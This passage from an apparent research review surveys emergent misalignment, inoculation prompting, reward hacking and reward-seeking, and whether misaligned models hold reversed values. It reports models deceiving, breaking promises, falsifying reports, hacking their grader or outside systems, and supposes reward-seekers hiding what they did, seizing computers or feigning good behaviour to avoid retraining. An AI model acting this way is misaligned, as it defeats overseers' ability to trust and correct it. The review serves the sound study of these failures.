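The last row qualifies the reassuring result from the original insecure-code experiment. In GPT-4.1, framing the code as material for a security course largely confined the misalignment to similar requests. In GPT-4o, the misalignment rate under the same prompts was only 0.3 per cent. Training on harmless examples afterwards reduced misalignment more than mixing them into the training data, although a small effect remained.

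Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. The inoculation prompt itself can set off the behaviour, as one would expect when that prompt tells the model to be evil. More worryingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, such as one to be direct and honest, also drew misaligned answers from models trained with an instruction to be evil, but not from the original model. In another experiment, a model inoculated with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing sometimes took on the unwanted character after being told never to adopt unexpected ones. Training had apparently linked the behaviour to the prompt's general form or wording as well as its meaning.

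This complicates the good results from inoculation against reward hacking, because an inoculated model that scores as well as the controls may still behave badly when a user's request looks like the training prompt. Coding assistants are likely to get such requests often.

Dubiński and colleagues separately tested two usual features of reinforcement learning, without using reinforcement learning itself. The model learns from its own answers, and it often writes out its reasoning before answering. They first trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Under the same prompt, 21.6 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on another model's answers, and 11.6 per cent after training on its own. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under milder prompts.

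Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 per cent of the time after training on another model's wrong answers without reasoning, and 3.1 per cent after training on wrong answers with reasoning. The reasoning typically noted that the user wanted an incorrect answer, so it may have acted as a longer and more specific inoculation. But when the researchers removed the reasoning before training, the rate was still only 6.3 per cent, so much of the improvement came from something else about those answers.

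These results may explain why inoculation worked so well at Anthropic, where the models learned from their own answers and reasoned throughout, but they don't show that the problem disappears in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations after their models had learned to hack. This removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks.

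### Training a model against its own beliefs

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause. They argue that training can misalign a model by making it state things it still represents as false. If they are right, training data can misalign a model even when it is not harmful and doesn't suggest any ill will.

They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In trivia, for example, a mildly wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. As the maths answers went from mildly to extremely wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 to over 60 per cent, with little loss of general ability. The trained models gave wrong answers when writing their own, but still assigned more probability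 to the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

Extremely wrong answers are also extremely odd, so this experiment alone can't separate disbelief from surprise or apparent bad faith. A further test held the false claim constant. For each of 12 recent news events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced two sets of training answers, one by instructing a model to assert a false outcome and the other by describing a coherent world in which that outcome had happened. They removed the instructions before training. The coherent-world answers produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and usually left the model believing the false claim. Among models trained on the instructed assertions, misalignment had a 0.96 correlation with how strongly the model retained the true fact internally.

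This is good evidence that belief matters, though the two sets of answers also differed in wording, which could have affected the result. The results also show a weakness in screening. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any of these false datasets, and neither the filter nor a test of the model's internal response could identify which version would cause more misalignment.

The account could be extended to reward hacking. A model that writes a program to satisfy a faulty test presents it as a solution, but can probably tell that it doesn't solve the problem. If the model is prompted only to pass the test, this conflict disappears because the program does what was requested. Jose and Stastny's documents would not remove the conflict, because they changed the model's opinion of hacking, not its knowledge of whether a program works. The extension therefore fits the success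 of the prompt and the failure of the documents.

So far this is speculation, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested neither reward hacking nor inoculation, and used only supervised training. Some evidence also counts against it. Golechha and colleagues found that with a stronger KL penalty, models often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway. If presenting a hack as honest work caused the damage, these models should have been the most misaligned, but they were less misaligned than models that discussed the hack openly. The comparison rests on very few runs, but repeating it with more could decide between the accounts.

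### What makes hacking spread

What the task appears to ask for is the most reliable influence on how far misalignment spreads. In both the insecure-code and the reward-hacking experiments, learning the same behaviour led to less misalignment elsewhere when the prompt gave a legitimate reason for it. Permission works best when it covers the exact behaviour and comes with the task. A general endorsement in earlier training is a poor substitute, even if the model repeats it convincingly when asked.

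The effects probably also depend on what the model already associates with hacking. The consequentialism experiment shows that such an association can determine what spreads along with hacking, and differences in these associations would help explain why the same kind of training affects models so differently. A model that connects hacking with villainous AI would be more likely to become broadly misaligned than one that treats it as a programming trick. Learning a wide variety of hacks that nobody names as reward hacking might therefore keep the effects narrow, but Yudelson and Ivanov's result could also reflect weak training or a failure to test the right contexts.

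Closing the loopholes is the safest remedy, since a model can't learn a hack that never earns a reward. If developers can't find every loophole, a specific inoculation prompt seems worth using, provided that they test the model on tasks that resemble its training as well as in ordinary conversation. Those tasks need to be run with the original prompt, close variations of it and prompts that forbid the hack.

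## Does a broadly misaligned model hold reversed values?

On present evidence, a broadly misaligned model probably does not hold reversed values. Models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training look more like assistants playing a bad character inconsistently than like agents whose preferences have been reversed. Some of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning itself, since training on harmless data also causes it. The evidence is thin, though, because most experiments count harmful answers, and a model could give many of those whether its values were reversed, it was playing a bad character, or it was damaged.

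### The Waluigi conjecture

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, Nardo (2023) conjectured that training a language model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite trait. The name comes from Waluigi, the wicked counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo treats a language model as a mixture of all the characters who could have produced the text so far, so a chatbot that has been polite for ten messages might be a polite character or a rude one pretending to be polite.

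Part of the argument is that rules and violations appear together in the text that models learn from. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants probably has members who discuss them. Stories also tend to give a hero an opponent with the opposite traits, so a model given the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can predict a character like Cruella De Vil.

The rest concerns the length of descriptions. Suppose a character has 20 traits, and it takes 10 bits to pick out each trait and one more to specify whether the character has it or its opposite. Describing the character from scratch takes 220 bits. Once that description exists, "the same with every sign flipped" takes only a few more. In Nardo's notation,

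K(opposite | character) ≪ K(opposite),

where K is the length of the shortest description and the bar means "given". If this is right, alignment training does the expensive work of specifying a good character, and a clever prompt or a little bad data only has to flip the signs. That would explain where a reversed goal could get its detailed information about human preferences.

But the argument applies to partial reversals as well as complete ones. Specifying which one of 20 signs to flip takes about four bits, and specifying any set of them takes 20, so about a million partly reversed characters also have short descriptions. One commenter pointed out that an evil twin in fiction usually differs from the original in one key respect, and that the rule-breaking character users had coaxed out of ChatGPT was still friendly and informative. Another reader noted that many traits have no exact opposite.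 The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. For a simple trait such as kindness, training may not make the opposite any easier to specify, because the model has already learned what "unkind" means.

Nardo also conjectured that conversations tend to end with the bad character in charge, because a rude character can be polite for a while but a polite one is never rude. A commenter replied with a small example. Suppose the good character always writes A, the bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and both are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds that the character is good, so after ten As the probability that it is bad is 1 in 1,025. Even before the first letter, the probability of ever seeing a B is at most one half.

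Another commenter objected that a model with a limited memory can't keep accumulating this evidence. If it sees only the last ten letters, the chance of a B stays at 1 in 2,050 for each new letter, so at least one B is more likely than not to appear within about 1,400 letters. With a memory of 100 letters, that would take around 10³⁰ letters. Nardo accepted that the change is not inevitable.

The main evidence in 2023 was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile in some conversations and, in the examples Nardo cited, never became friendly again. Commenters were not persuaded. One got ChatGPT to break a rule, but it behaved normally again at the next request. Another thought training had made ChatGPT harder to subvert, and that more capable models would respond better to strange prompts whether or not the conjecture was true.

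If alignment training makes the opposite character easy to reach, models without that training should be more resistant to emergent misalignment. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, a member of the team behind the insecure-code experiment reported that base models, which have had no such training, become misaligned too. Alignment training is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it could still strengthen it.

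### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, make a similar argument without relying on fiction. A model needs some internal representation of the difference between good and bad answers to give good ones reliably. They argue that the better alignment training separates this difference from everything else, the easier it becomes to reverse the difference and leave everything else alone.

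Suppose a model's internal states just before neutral and pro-Putin answers differ by roughly the same vector c across many prompts. Adding c to the state just before an answer then produces propaganda for Putin, and subtracting it produces the opposite. In a poorly aligned model, the neutral and pro-Putin states overlap, so adding c works less reliably.

In another of their examples, ChatGPT refused to rewrite a neutral sentence about the invasion of Ukraine to justify the attack, but agreed to turn a justification into a neutral sentence. Someone without access to the model's internals could collect many such pairs, swap the inputs and outputs, and train a second model to turn neutral text into propaganda.

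In both examples, an adversary reverses the output on purpose. West and Aydin offer them as illustrations and do not measure how the risk changes as alignment improves. The second example does not change the original model's values. For the paradox to explain an accidental reversal, ordinary training would have to push the model across the same internal line.

### Directions that exist before the bad training

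Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found something like that line in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before giving it any bad data. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so any differences in the model's internal state had to come from it.

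Nadaf extracted the four main directions of difference for each of four subjects, including code. The four sets had an overlap score of 0.51, where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008. About 82 per cent of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style.

Nadaf then blocked these directions to test whether they matter. Blocking a direction means removing it from the model's internal state whenever the model processes text, so that later layers can't use it.

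| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with these directions blocked during training | 0% |
| The same, with random directions blocked | 27.5% |
| No bad training, directions added at increasing strength | 0% rising to 45.4% |
| No bad training, a random direction added | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the bad training uses something already present in the model. However, blocking the directions only after training had finished removed about a third of the misalignment, so the rest may arise in other ways. The blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, with its score on the narrow task falling from 0.90 to 0. Blocking may therefore have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, rather than just stopping the bad advice from affecting its behaviour on other tasks.

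Nadaf also started from a model that had already been through alignment training. The directions could come from that training, as the paradox suggests, or from the pretraining text, which describes plenty of reckless people. Repeating the extraction on a base model would help to show which. All the measurements also come from one model.

Even a complete switch along these directions would not obviously reverse the model's values. The directions separate reckless speakers from careful ones, and a reckless speaker ignores harm without seeking it.

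Other training data point more clearly to a character. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, told Qureshi (2026) about a model trained on innocuous preferences, such as a favourite soup and composer, that matched Adolf Hitler's. The model began to identify as him. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, studied the misalignment that follows training on unpopular artistic tastes and attributed it to their unpopularity. A taste in soup can suggest what sort of person is speaking, even though it carries almost no information about how to rank outcomes.

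### What a reversal would predict

If the original assistant ranks outcomes by a utility function U, a model with reversed values ranks them by −U. It should be as capable as the original and hold its preferences as firmly, whereas the rival accounts predict otherwise.

| | Reversed values | Villainous character | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes | Backwards on every topic, and as firm as before | Bad where the character is bad, ordinary elsewhere | Weak or unstable |
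| Conduct | Pursues bad outcomes as competently as the original pursued good ones | Fits the role, which may or may not include careful planning | Harmful at times, with no consistent aim |
| Self-description | Matches conduct, unless the model is lying | Matches the character | Changes from one question to the next |

### Do the rankings turn round?

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) come close to testing this directly in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 insecure programs, then had the models choose between a good and a bad option in hypothetical situations. On questions about harm, the original models never chose the harmful option, while the code models chose it 19 per cent of the time and the trivia models 92 per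 cent.

The 92 per cent figure could reflect ordinary selfishness as well as reversed values, because of how the options are worded. In the example given, the harmful option is "accepting or increasing harm if it serves your goals", which any ruthless character with selfish aims would also choose.

They also gave the models a 36-item questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and equality, and separately asked them to describe their own moral leanings. A score of −0.5 is the original model's usual leaning, 0 is no leaning, and 0.5 is the opposite leaning. If a model's values were exactly reversed, its scores would change only in sign.

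| Measure | Original models | After training on wrong trivia | Exact reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | −0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Own description of moral leanings | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The trivia models crossed the midpoint but ended well short of a complete reversal, and their descriptions of themselves were close to neutral. The code models scored −0.29 on the questionnaire, further from a reversal than the original models. The changes were especially large for care, while for equality and purity the reversal appeared in the self-descriptions but not in the questionnaire. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that some of the questions are ambiguous, so the numbers are rough. Still, a reversal should produce a uniform change, and these changes varied between values.

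Another check is how firm a model's preferences are. *Utility Engineering* found that ordinary language models have surprisingly coherent preferences, and that this coherence emerges as models grow. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* applies the same method to models that researchers had trained to behave oddly, including emergently misaligned ones.

The calculation, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets it out, uses 12,500 comparisons among 500 items to give each item a utility μ. The estimated probability that the model prefers A to B is then

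Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Decisiveness" is the average distance of these probabilities from one half, scaled so that 0 means complete indifference and 1 a perfectly firm ranking.

Reversing the sign of every μ would turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.1, which is just as far from one half, so a pure reversal would leave decisiveness unchanged. But Arcadia Alignment found that decisiveness fell consistently in emergently misaligned models of different sizes. It also fell in almost all the other altered models, including some trained to be poetic or flattering, so the drop is not specific to misalignment. A commenter accepted that this measure might capture something real but thought the other signs of damage were weak, because scores on a general knowledge test hardly fell.

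Many studies compare the probabilities that a model assigns to a good and a bad answer. The bad answer's relative probability can rise while the good answer remains more likely, so a rise alone does not show a reversal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also warns that this measure does not directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned text.

Nadaf's controls show that training can greatly raise the log-probability of misaligned answers in a model that still rarely gives them. Training on harmless data from four subjects raised the average log-probability of misaligned answers by 115, almost as much as the 128 from harmful data. Yet only 1 per cent of the first model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27 per cent of the second's. The reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* are still a much clearer case of a reversed ranking than any of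 these language models, though the reversal is mainly on advice.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether a model's description of itself matches its behaviour. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, and asked which it resembled more. They also asked each model 350 questions designed to measure harmfulness, ten times each, and counted the questions that got at least one harmful answer.

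| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or extreme-sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security | 97% | 0% |
| Legal | 92% | 0% |

The researchers call the models in the last three rows "inverted-persona" models. The term refers to the mismatch between how these models behave and how they describe themselves, not to reversed values.

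A second test gave the same split. Each model was given its own earlier answer and an alternative, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own answer 99 per cent of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when it was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time when it was very harmful.

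Deception is a poor explanation for these models' claims to be aligned. A capable agent with reversed values might make such claims to avoid correction, but it would also hide its harmful behaviour, and these models openly gave harmful answers to most of the questions.

The three models whose self-descriptions matched their conduct may have reversed values, but they could just as well be playing a villainous character. A model playing a malicious assistant can describe itself as malicious without any access to its own workings. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the internal directions for harmful conduct and for self-description were nearly at right angles in every model, including those whose self-descriptions matched their conduct. If that result holds up, the match does not come from a single internal setting that controls both.

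Models trained on insecure code also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report that their GPT-4o model answered "No" when asked whether it was aligned with human values. The Qwen model chose the aligned description every time, but the questions were different, which may explain part of the contrast.

Another result is easier to explain if the model is playing a character than if its values are reversed. After training models on bad advice, Weckauff and colleagues trained them on 600 examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious, and harmful answers became less common. Training on 600 examples in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount. The researchers suggest that both sets may have strengthened the standard assistant character, because in both the assistant talks about its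 nature as an AI. This explanation is incomplete, since examples about self-awareness did not have the same effect.

### Competent villains or unstable actors?

Early emergently misaligned models often gave incoherent answers. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the most misaligned open model in the original study gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time and incoherent ones 33 per cent. The paper's conference version reports that new training data raised coherence from 67 to 99 per cent. Much of the early incoherence therefore came from the original training data rather than from misalignment itself.

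Coherence here means only that an answer makes sense. An agent could write sensible answers and still be unable to carry out a plan. The commentary *On Emergent Misalignment* describes the behaviour as stereotyped and lacking strategy, with the model producing whatever sounds most evil at that moment.

The uneven spread of bad answers across questions is also hard to reconcile with a consistent aim. Nadaf's misaligned model gave no misaligned answers to 25 of 83 questions, but gave them nearly half the time to some others. In tests by Golechha and colleagues, misbehaviour after reward hacking was similarly concentrated. An agent that aimed for bad outcomes everywhere, and was not hiding it, should do harm more evenly. But questions that call for a single answer can't test whether a model pursues a goal over the long term, so competence remains the least tested of the predictions.

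Costa and Vicente argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that harmful training damages a model's ability to play different characters. They had models from four families play 100 characters. Each character answered 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, and answered each question ten times. They compared the original models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code.

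The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the 0 to 5 scale rose from 19 per cent in the original model to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after training on secure code. Reversing the scale turns 0 into 5 and 4 into 1, which leaves the share of extreme answers unchanged, so reversal alone cannot explain these increases.

Answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measure repeatability as the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers. It fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code, so the spread roughly quadrupled, and by 60 per cent after training on secure code. But large swings were more specific to insecure code. After training on it, GPT-4o's repeated answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after secure code and none in the original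 model.

General damage does not explain this, because none of the four families showed a detectable loss on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o got all 300 answers right on a simple task of looking up numbers in a table. The researchers examined the internals of only one model. Its states for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than in the original or the control, most clearly in the last layers.

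The test measures how well a model plays the characters it is given, so it doesn't reveal the assistant's own values. A model could have reversed values and also be worse at playing characters. But the Waluigi argument and the alignment paradox both describe a flip that leaves everything else unchanged, and here the model also became less stable at playing characters. "Erratic" is not a full description either, because much of the instability also appears after training on secure code, which did not produce the same fall in alignment scores. Costa and Vicente think that harmful training may both move the assistant towards a darker character and damage the model's ability to play characters, which fits the evidence better than either change alone.

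### A more direct test

Existing tools could test for reversed values more directly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) makes models choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from one country, then fits a utility to those choices and checks whether it rises with the number saved. For a model with ordinary values, the rank correlation between utility and number saved should be close to 1. For a reversed model it should be close to −1 for every country, religion and animal species, and for an erratic model it should be close to 0. A model playing a villain based on a particular person might score near 1 for that person's own side and near −1 for the enemy.

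The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) can present an aligned and a misaligned answer as lettered options in random order, although the paper reports only answers that models wrote freely. Either test would need a control model given the same amount of harmless training, since fine-tuning alone can weaken preferences. Unreadable answers would also need careful handling, because *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts each one as half a vote for each option, which would make a model that often writes nonsense look indifferent.

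A reversed ranking would also have to show up in behaviour, and it did not in the Llama model trained with DPO on swapped labels.

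## When do reward hacking and goal inversion lead to opposite outcomes?

Reward hacking does harm when it draws a system away from a sound objective, but it can prevent harm when it draws the system away from a reversed one. If the grader (whatever scores the system's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of tests) is corrected, a system that seeks a high score will usually follow it, while a system with a reversed goal of its own may ignore it. Some remedies for reward hacking or goal inversion therefore do nothing for the other, or make it worse.

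### Four cases

The numbers in this example are invented. A system earns reward according to a score. Pursuing the intended objective is worth +10 to its designers, and pursuing its negation is worth −10. The system can also tamper with the score, for instance by writing the highest value into the file that stores it. If it does this and nothing else, the result is worth 0.

| What the score measures | The system pursues it | The system tampers with the score |
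|---|---|---|
| The intended objective | +10 | 0 |
| Its negation | −10 | 0 |

Hacking makes the outcome worse for the designers by 10 when the objective is right and better by 10 when it is reversed. The score is high whether or not the system hacks and whether or not the objective is reversed, so the designers can't tell from the score which of the four cases they are in.

The small model of the GPT-2 bug in an earlier section behaved like the bottom row. With the reward reversed and only a weak KL penalty, an error in the reward model shifted the policy from explicit text to nonsense.

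This is a poor reason to leave loopholes open. If the objective is reversed with probability p, a system that pursues it is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p, on average, which is better than 0 whenever p is below one half. Designers who think a reversal is more likely than that should fix the sign before training.

The zeros in the table are correct only if tampering is harmless in itself. If tampering does damage d, hacking is 10 + d worse than not hacking when the objective is right, and only 10 − d better when it is reversed. If d is more than 10, hacking is the worse result in both rows.

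Reward hacking could easily do great damage if the system goes on to protect its reward. Operators who find an idle system with a perfect score will want to reset it, so a system that cares about its future score has a reason to hide what it has done or to take control of the computers they would use. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, warn that a model that seeks reward might, in the extreme, try to seize the process that produces it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, mentions an incident in which models pursuing a high score hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although training had presumably never rewarded that action.

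How far a system would go to protect its score depends partly on how long it cares about it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode (a single run of a task). Such a system would have little reason to guard its score after the run ended, though it could still do serious damage before then. A system that wanted high scores indefinitely would be much more dangerous, and the assumption that tampering is worth 0 would be badly wrong for it.

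### What happens when the grader changes

A system can get a high score by tampering or by doing exactly what the grader rewards. In the second case, the designers can change what the system does by changing the grader. The next table uses the same invented values to compare such a system with two that have fixed goals.

| System | Grader rewards the intended objective | Grader rewards its negation |
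|---|---|---|
| Does whatever it believes the grader rewards | +10 | −10 |
| Has learned the intended goal | +10 | +10 |
| Has learned the reverse of the intended goal | −10 | −10 |

If designers discover a sign error in the grader, they can correct the reward-seeking system by correcting the grader. The system with a fixed reversed goal goes on doing harm unless they also retrain it, and if it is capable enough, it might behave well for a while to avoid being retrained. The system with a fixed good goal does no harm even while the grader is wrong. Reward-seeking is therefore better than a fixed reversed goal but worse than a fixed good one.

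A system can hack its reward without seeking reward. Meinke points out that the boat that circled the lagoon had no concept of a reward to seek. It had learned a way of steering that scored well. A language model may likewise learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without considering who is grading it, and that habit would continue under a better grader until training removed it. A model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, it may notice that it could copy the expected answers into its program, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and write an honest program instead.

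### The agent that followed the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent's learned goal did not respond to reward. The agent moves around a three-dimensional space full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes at random between episodes. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot and usually got the order right on its first try.

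The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake and look for the right order itself. But it kept following the anti-expert and its losses grew, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

The reward was correct throughout, so the specified objective was not reversed. The learned goal, which was something like "follow your partner", was not reversed either. It matched the intended goal perfectly during training and diverged from it only when the partner changed. The result was still worse than doing nothing, so the outcome was reversed without either kind of goal inversion.

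An agent that sought reward would have done much better here. After seeing the first penalty, it would have stopped following the bot and started to explore, as the designers wanted. When the reward is correct and the system can see it, reward-seeking leads to the intended behaviour, while a fixed goal can lead to the opposite.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the system's behaviour fits an unintended goal, though it is still capable of what the intended goal requires. By contrast, when they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That was a failure of ability, and the agent lost far less reward. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally, so the experiment can't establish that the agent "wanted" to follow anyone. They also tested the agent without training it further, and continued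 training alongside the anti-expert would probably have stopped the agent from following it.

Which of several goals an agent learns seems to depend on which features stand out. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, tested the agents in over 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalise. Their study did not include the anti-expert experiment, but a moving partner that always leads to reward is a very salient feature.

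### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that cares about the grader's verdict and one that cares about the user's wishes behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents the grader prefers a feature f and the developer prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents the preferences are the other way round. Their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines

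grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, developer doesn't) − rate of f (developer wants f, grader doesn't).

If the first copy uses the feature in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap.

The features were matters of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, so the model had no other strong reason to prefer either option. The researchers conveyed the preferences through documents, about 20 million tokens for each model, because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. The documents had to give two parties opposing preferences, because in early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style,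 concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted that style.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure always identified the party each version had been trained to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to whoever appeared in the documents.

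A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without the tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. The late snapshot is more worrying, but it also broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership demanded in that condition's documents that it finish the task. We would expect this from the first row of the table of systems, because a model that follows its grader more closely behaves better under a good grader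 and worse under a bad one.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking also seem to occur together. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained to hack changed far less, and Redwood's impression was that it had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

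The o3 results come from a single training run, and the model that OpenAI released also had safety training. Most of the tests involved coding, but the honesty result also held in one where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid negative consequences. The upward trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The researchers matched the two sets of documents for length, variety and tone, but can't rule out that something in the wording favoured the grader. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general. In the early snapshot, both versions lowered the rate of broken promises well below its usual level.

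It is not yet clear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. Meinke, who worked on the original study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Olmo looks like a counterexample, unless its training was too short or too uniform to produce the effect. Evidence from another developer gives Meinke's view some indirect support. Højmark and colleagues report that an Anthropic monitor found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

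The measure also does not distinguish a system that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification and pursue another goal later. Højmark and colleagues would count both as reward-seeking, since both follow the grader while it monitors them. This matters for goal inversion because a system with reversed values that was waiting to act on them could have a very large grader gap. Correcting its grader would correct its behaviour only until the grader lost its power over the system.

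### Which traits spread in training

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common when attempts that show it score better than attempts that don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures, and tests it on several training methods and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. The variety needed follows roughly a power law in the initial rarity.

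A different toy calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model can make an ordinary attempt at a task, use a trick that works only in the current environment, or try to work out what the grader will reward. These strategies start with weights of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. Each training step takes place in one environment and multiplies the weights of that environment's trick and the grader strategy by 1.01. Each strategy's share is its weight divided by the total.

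| Strategy | Share at the start | After 1,000 steps in one environment | After 100 steps in each of ten environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 99% | 0.5% | 32% |
| Trick for that environment | 1% | 98.5% | 1% |
| Working out what the grader wants | 0.01% | 1% | 67% |

In one environment, the trick comes to dominate because it started out a hundred times more common than the grader strategy. With ten environments, training reinforces each trick for only 100 steps but the grader strategy for all 1,000. The calculation leaves out a good deal, most obviously that a model can't learn from a strategy it never tries.

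Any strategy that works everywhere would have the same advantage, including doing what the user wants. Varied training doesn't favour reward-seeking over doing what the user wants as long as both score equally well, but reward-seeking scores higher in environments where the grader is wrong. Højmark and colleagues conclude that widening the training alone may not remove reward-seeking. By contrast, a model that openly acts on a fixed reversed goal loses reward wherever the grader is right, so training with a correct grader should make such a goal rarer, while a reversed grader would make it more common.

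### Remedies that help one case and harm the other

Stopping training early works when the proxy goes wrong late. For the robot that could idle, dust or polish, the early-stopping rule kept all the gain from a flawed proxy. If training instead uses the owner's values with the signs reversed, the robot dusts less and idles more from the first step. The true return has dropped from 1.33 to 0.40 by the time the robot stops dusting, and reaches 0 when it only idles. Stopping early limits the damage, but the robot would still do better without this training.

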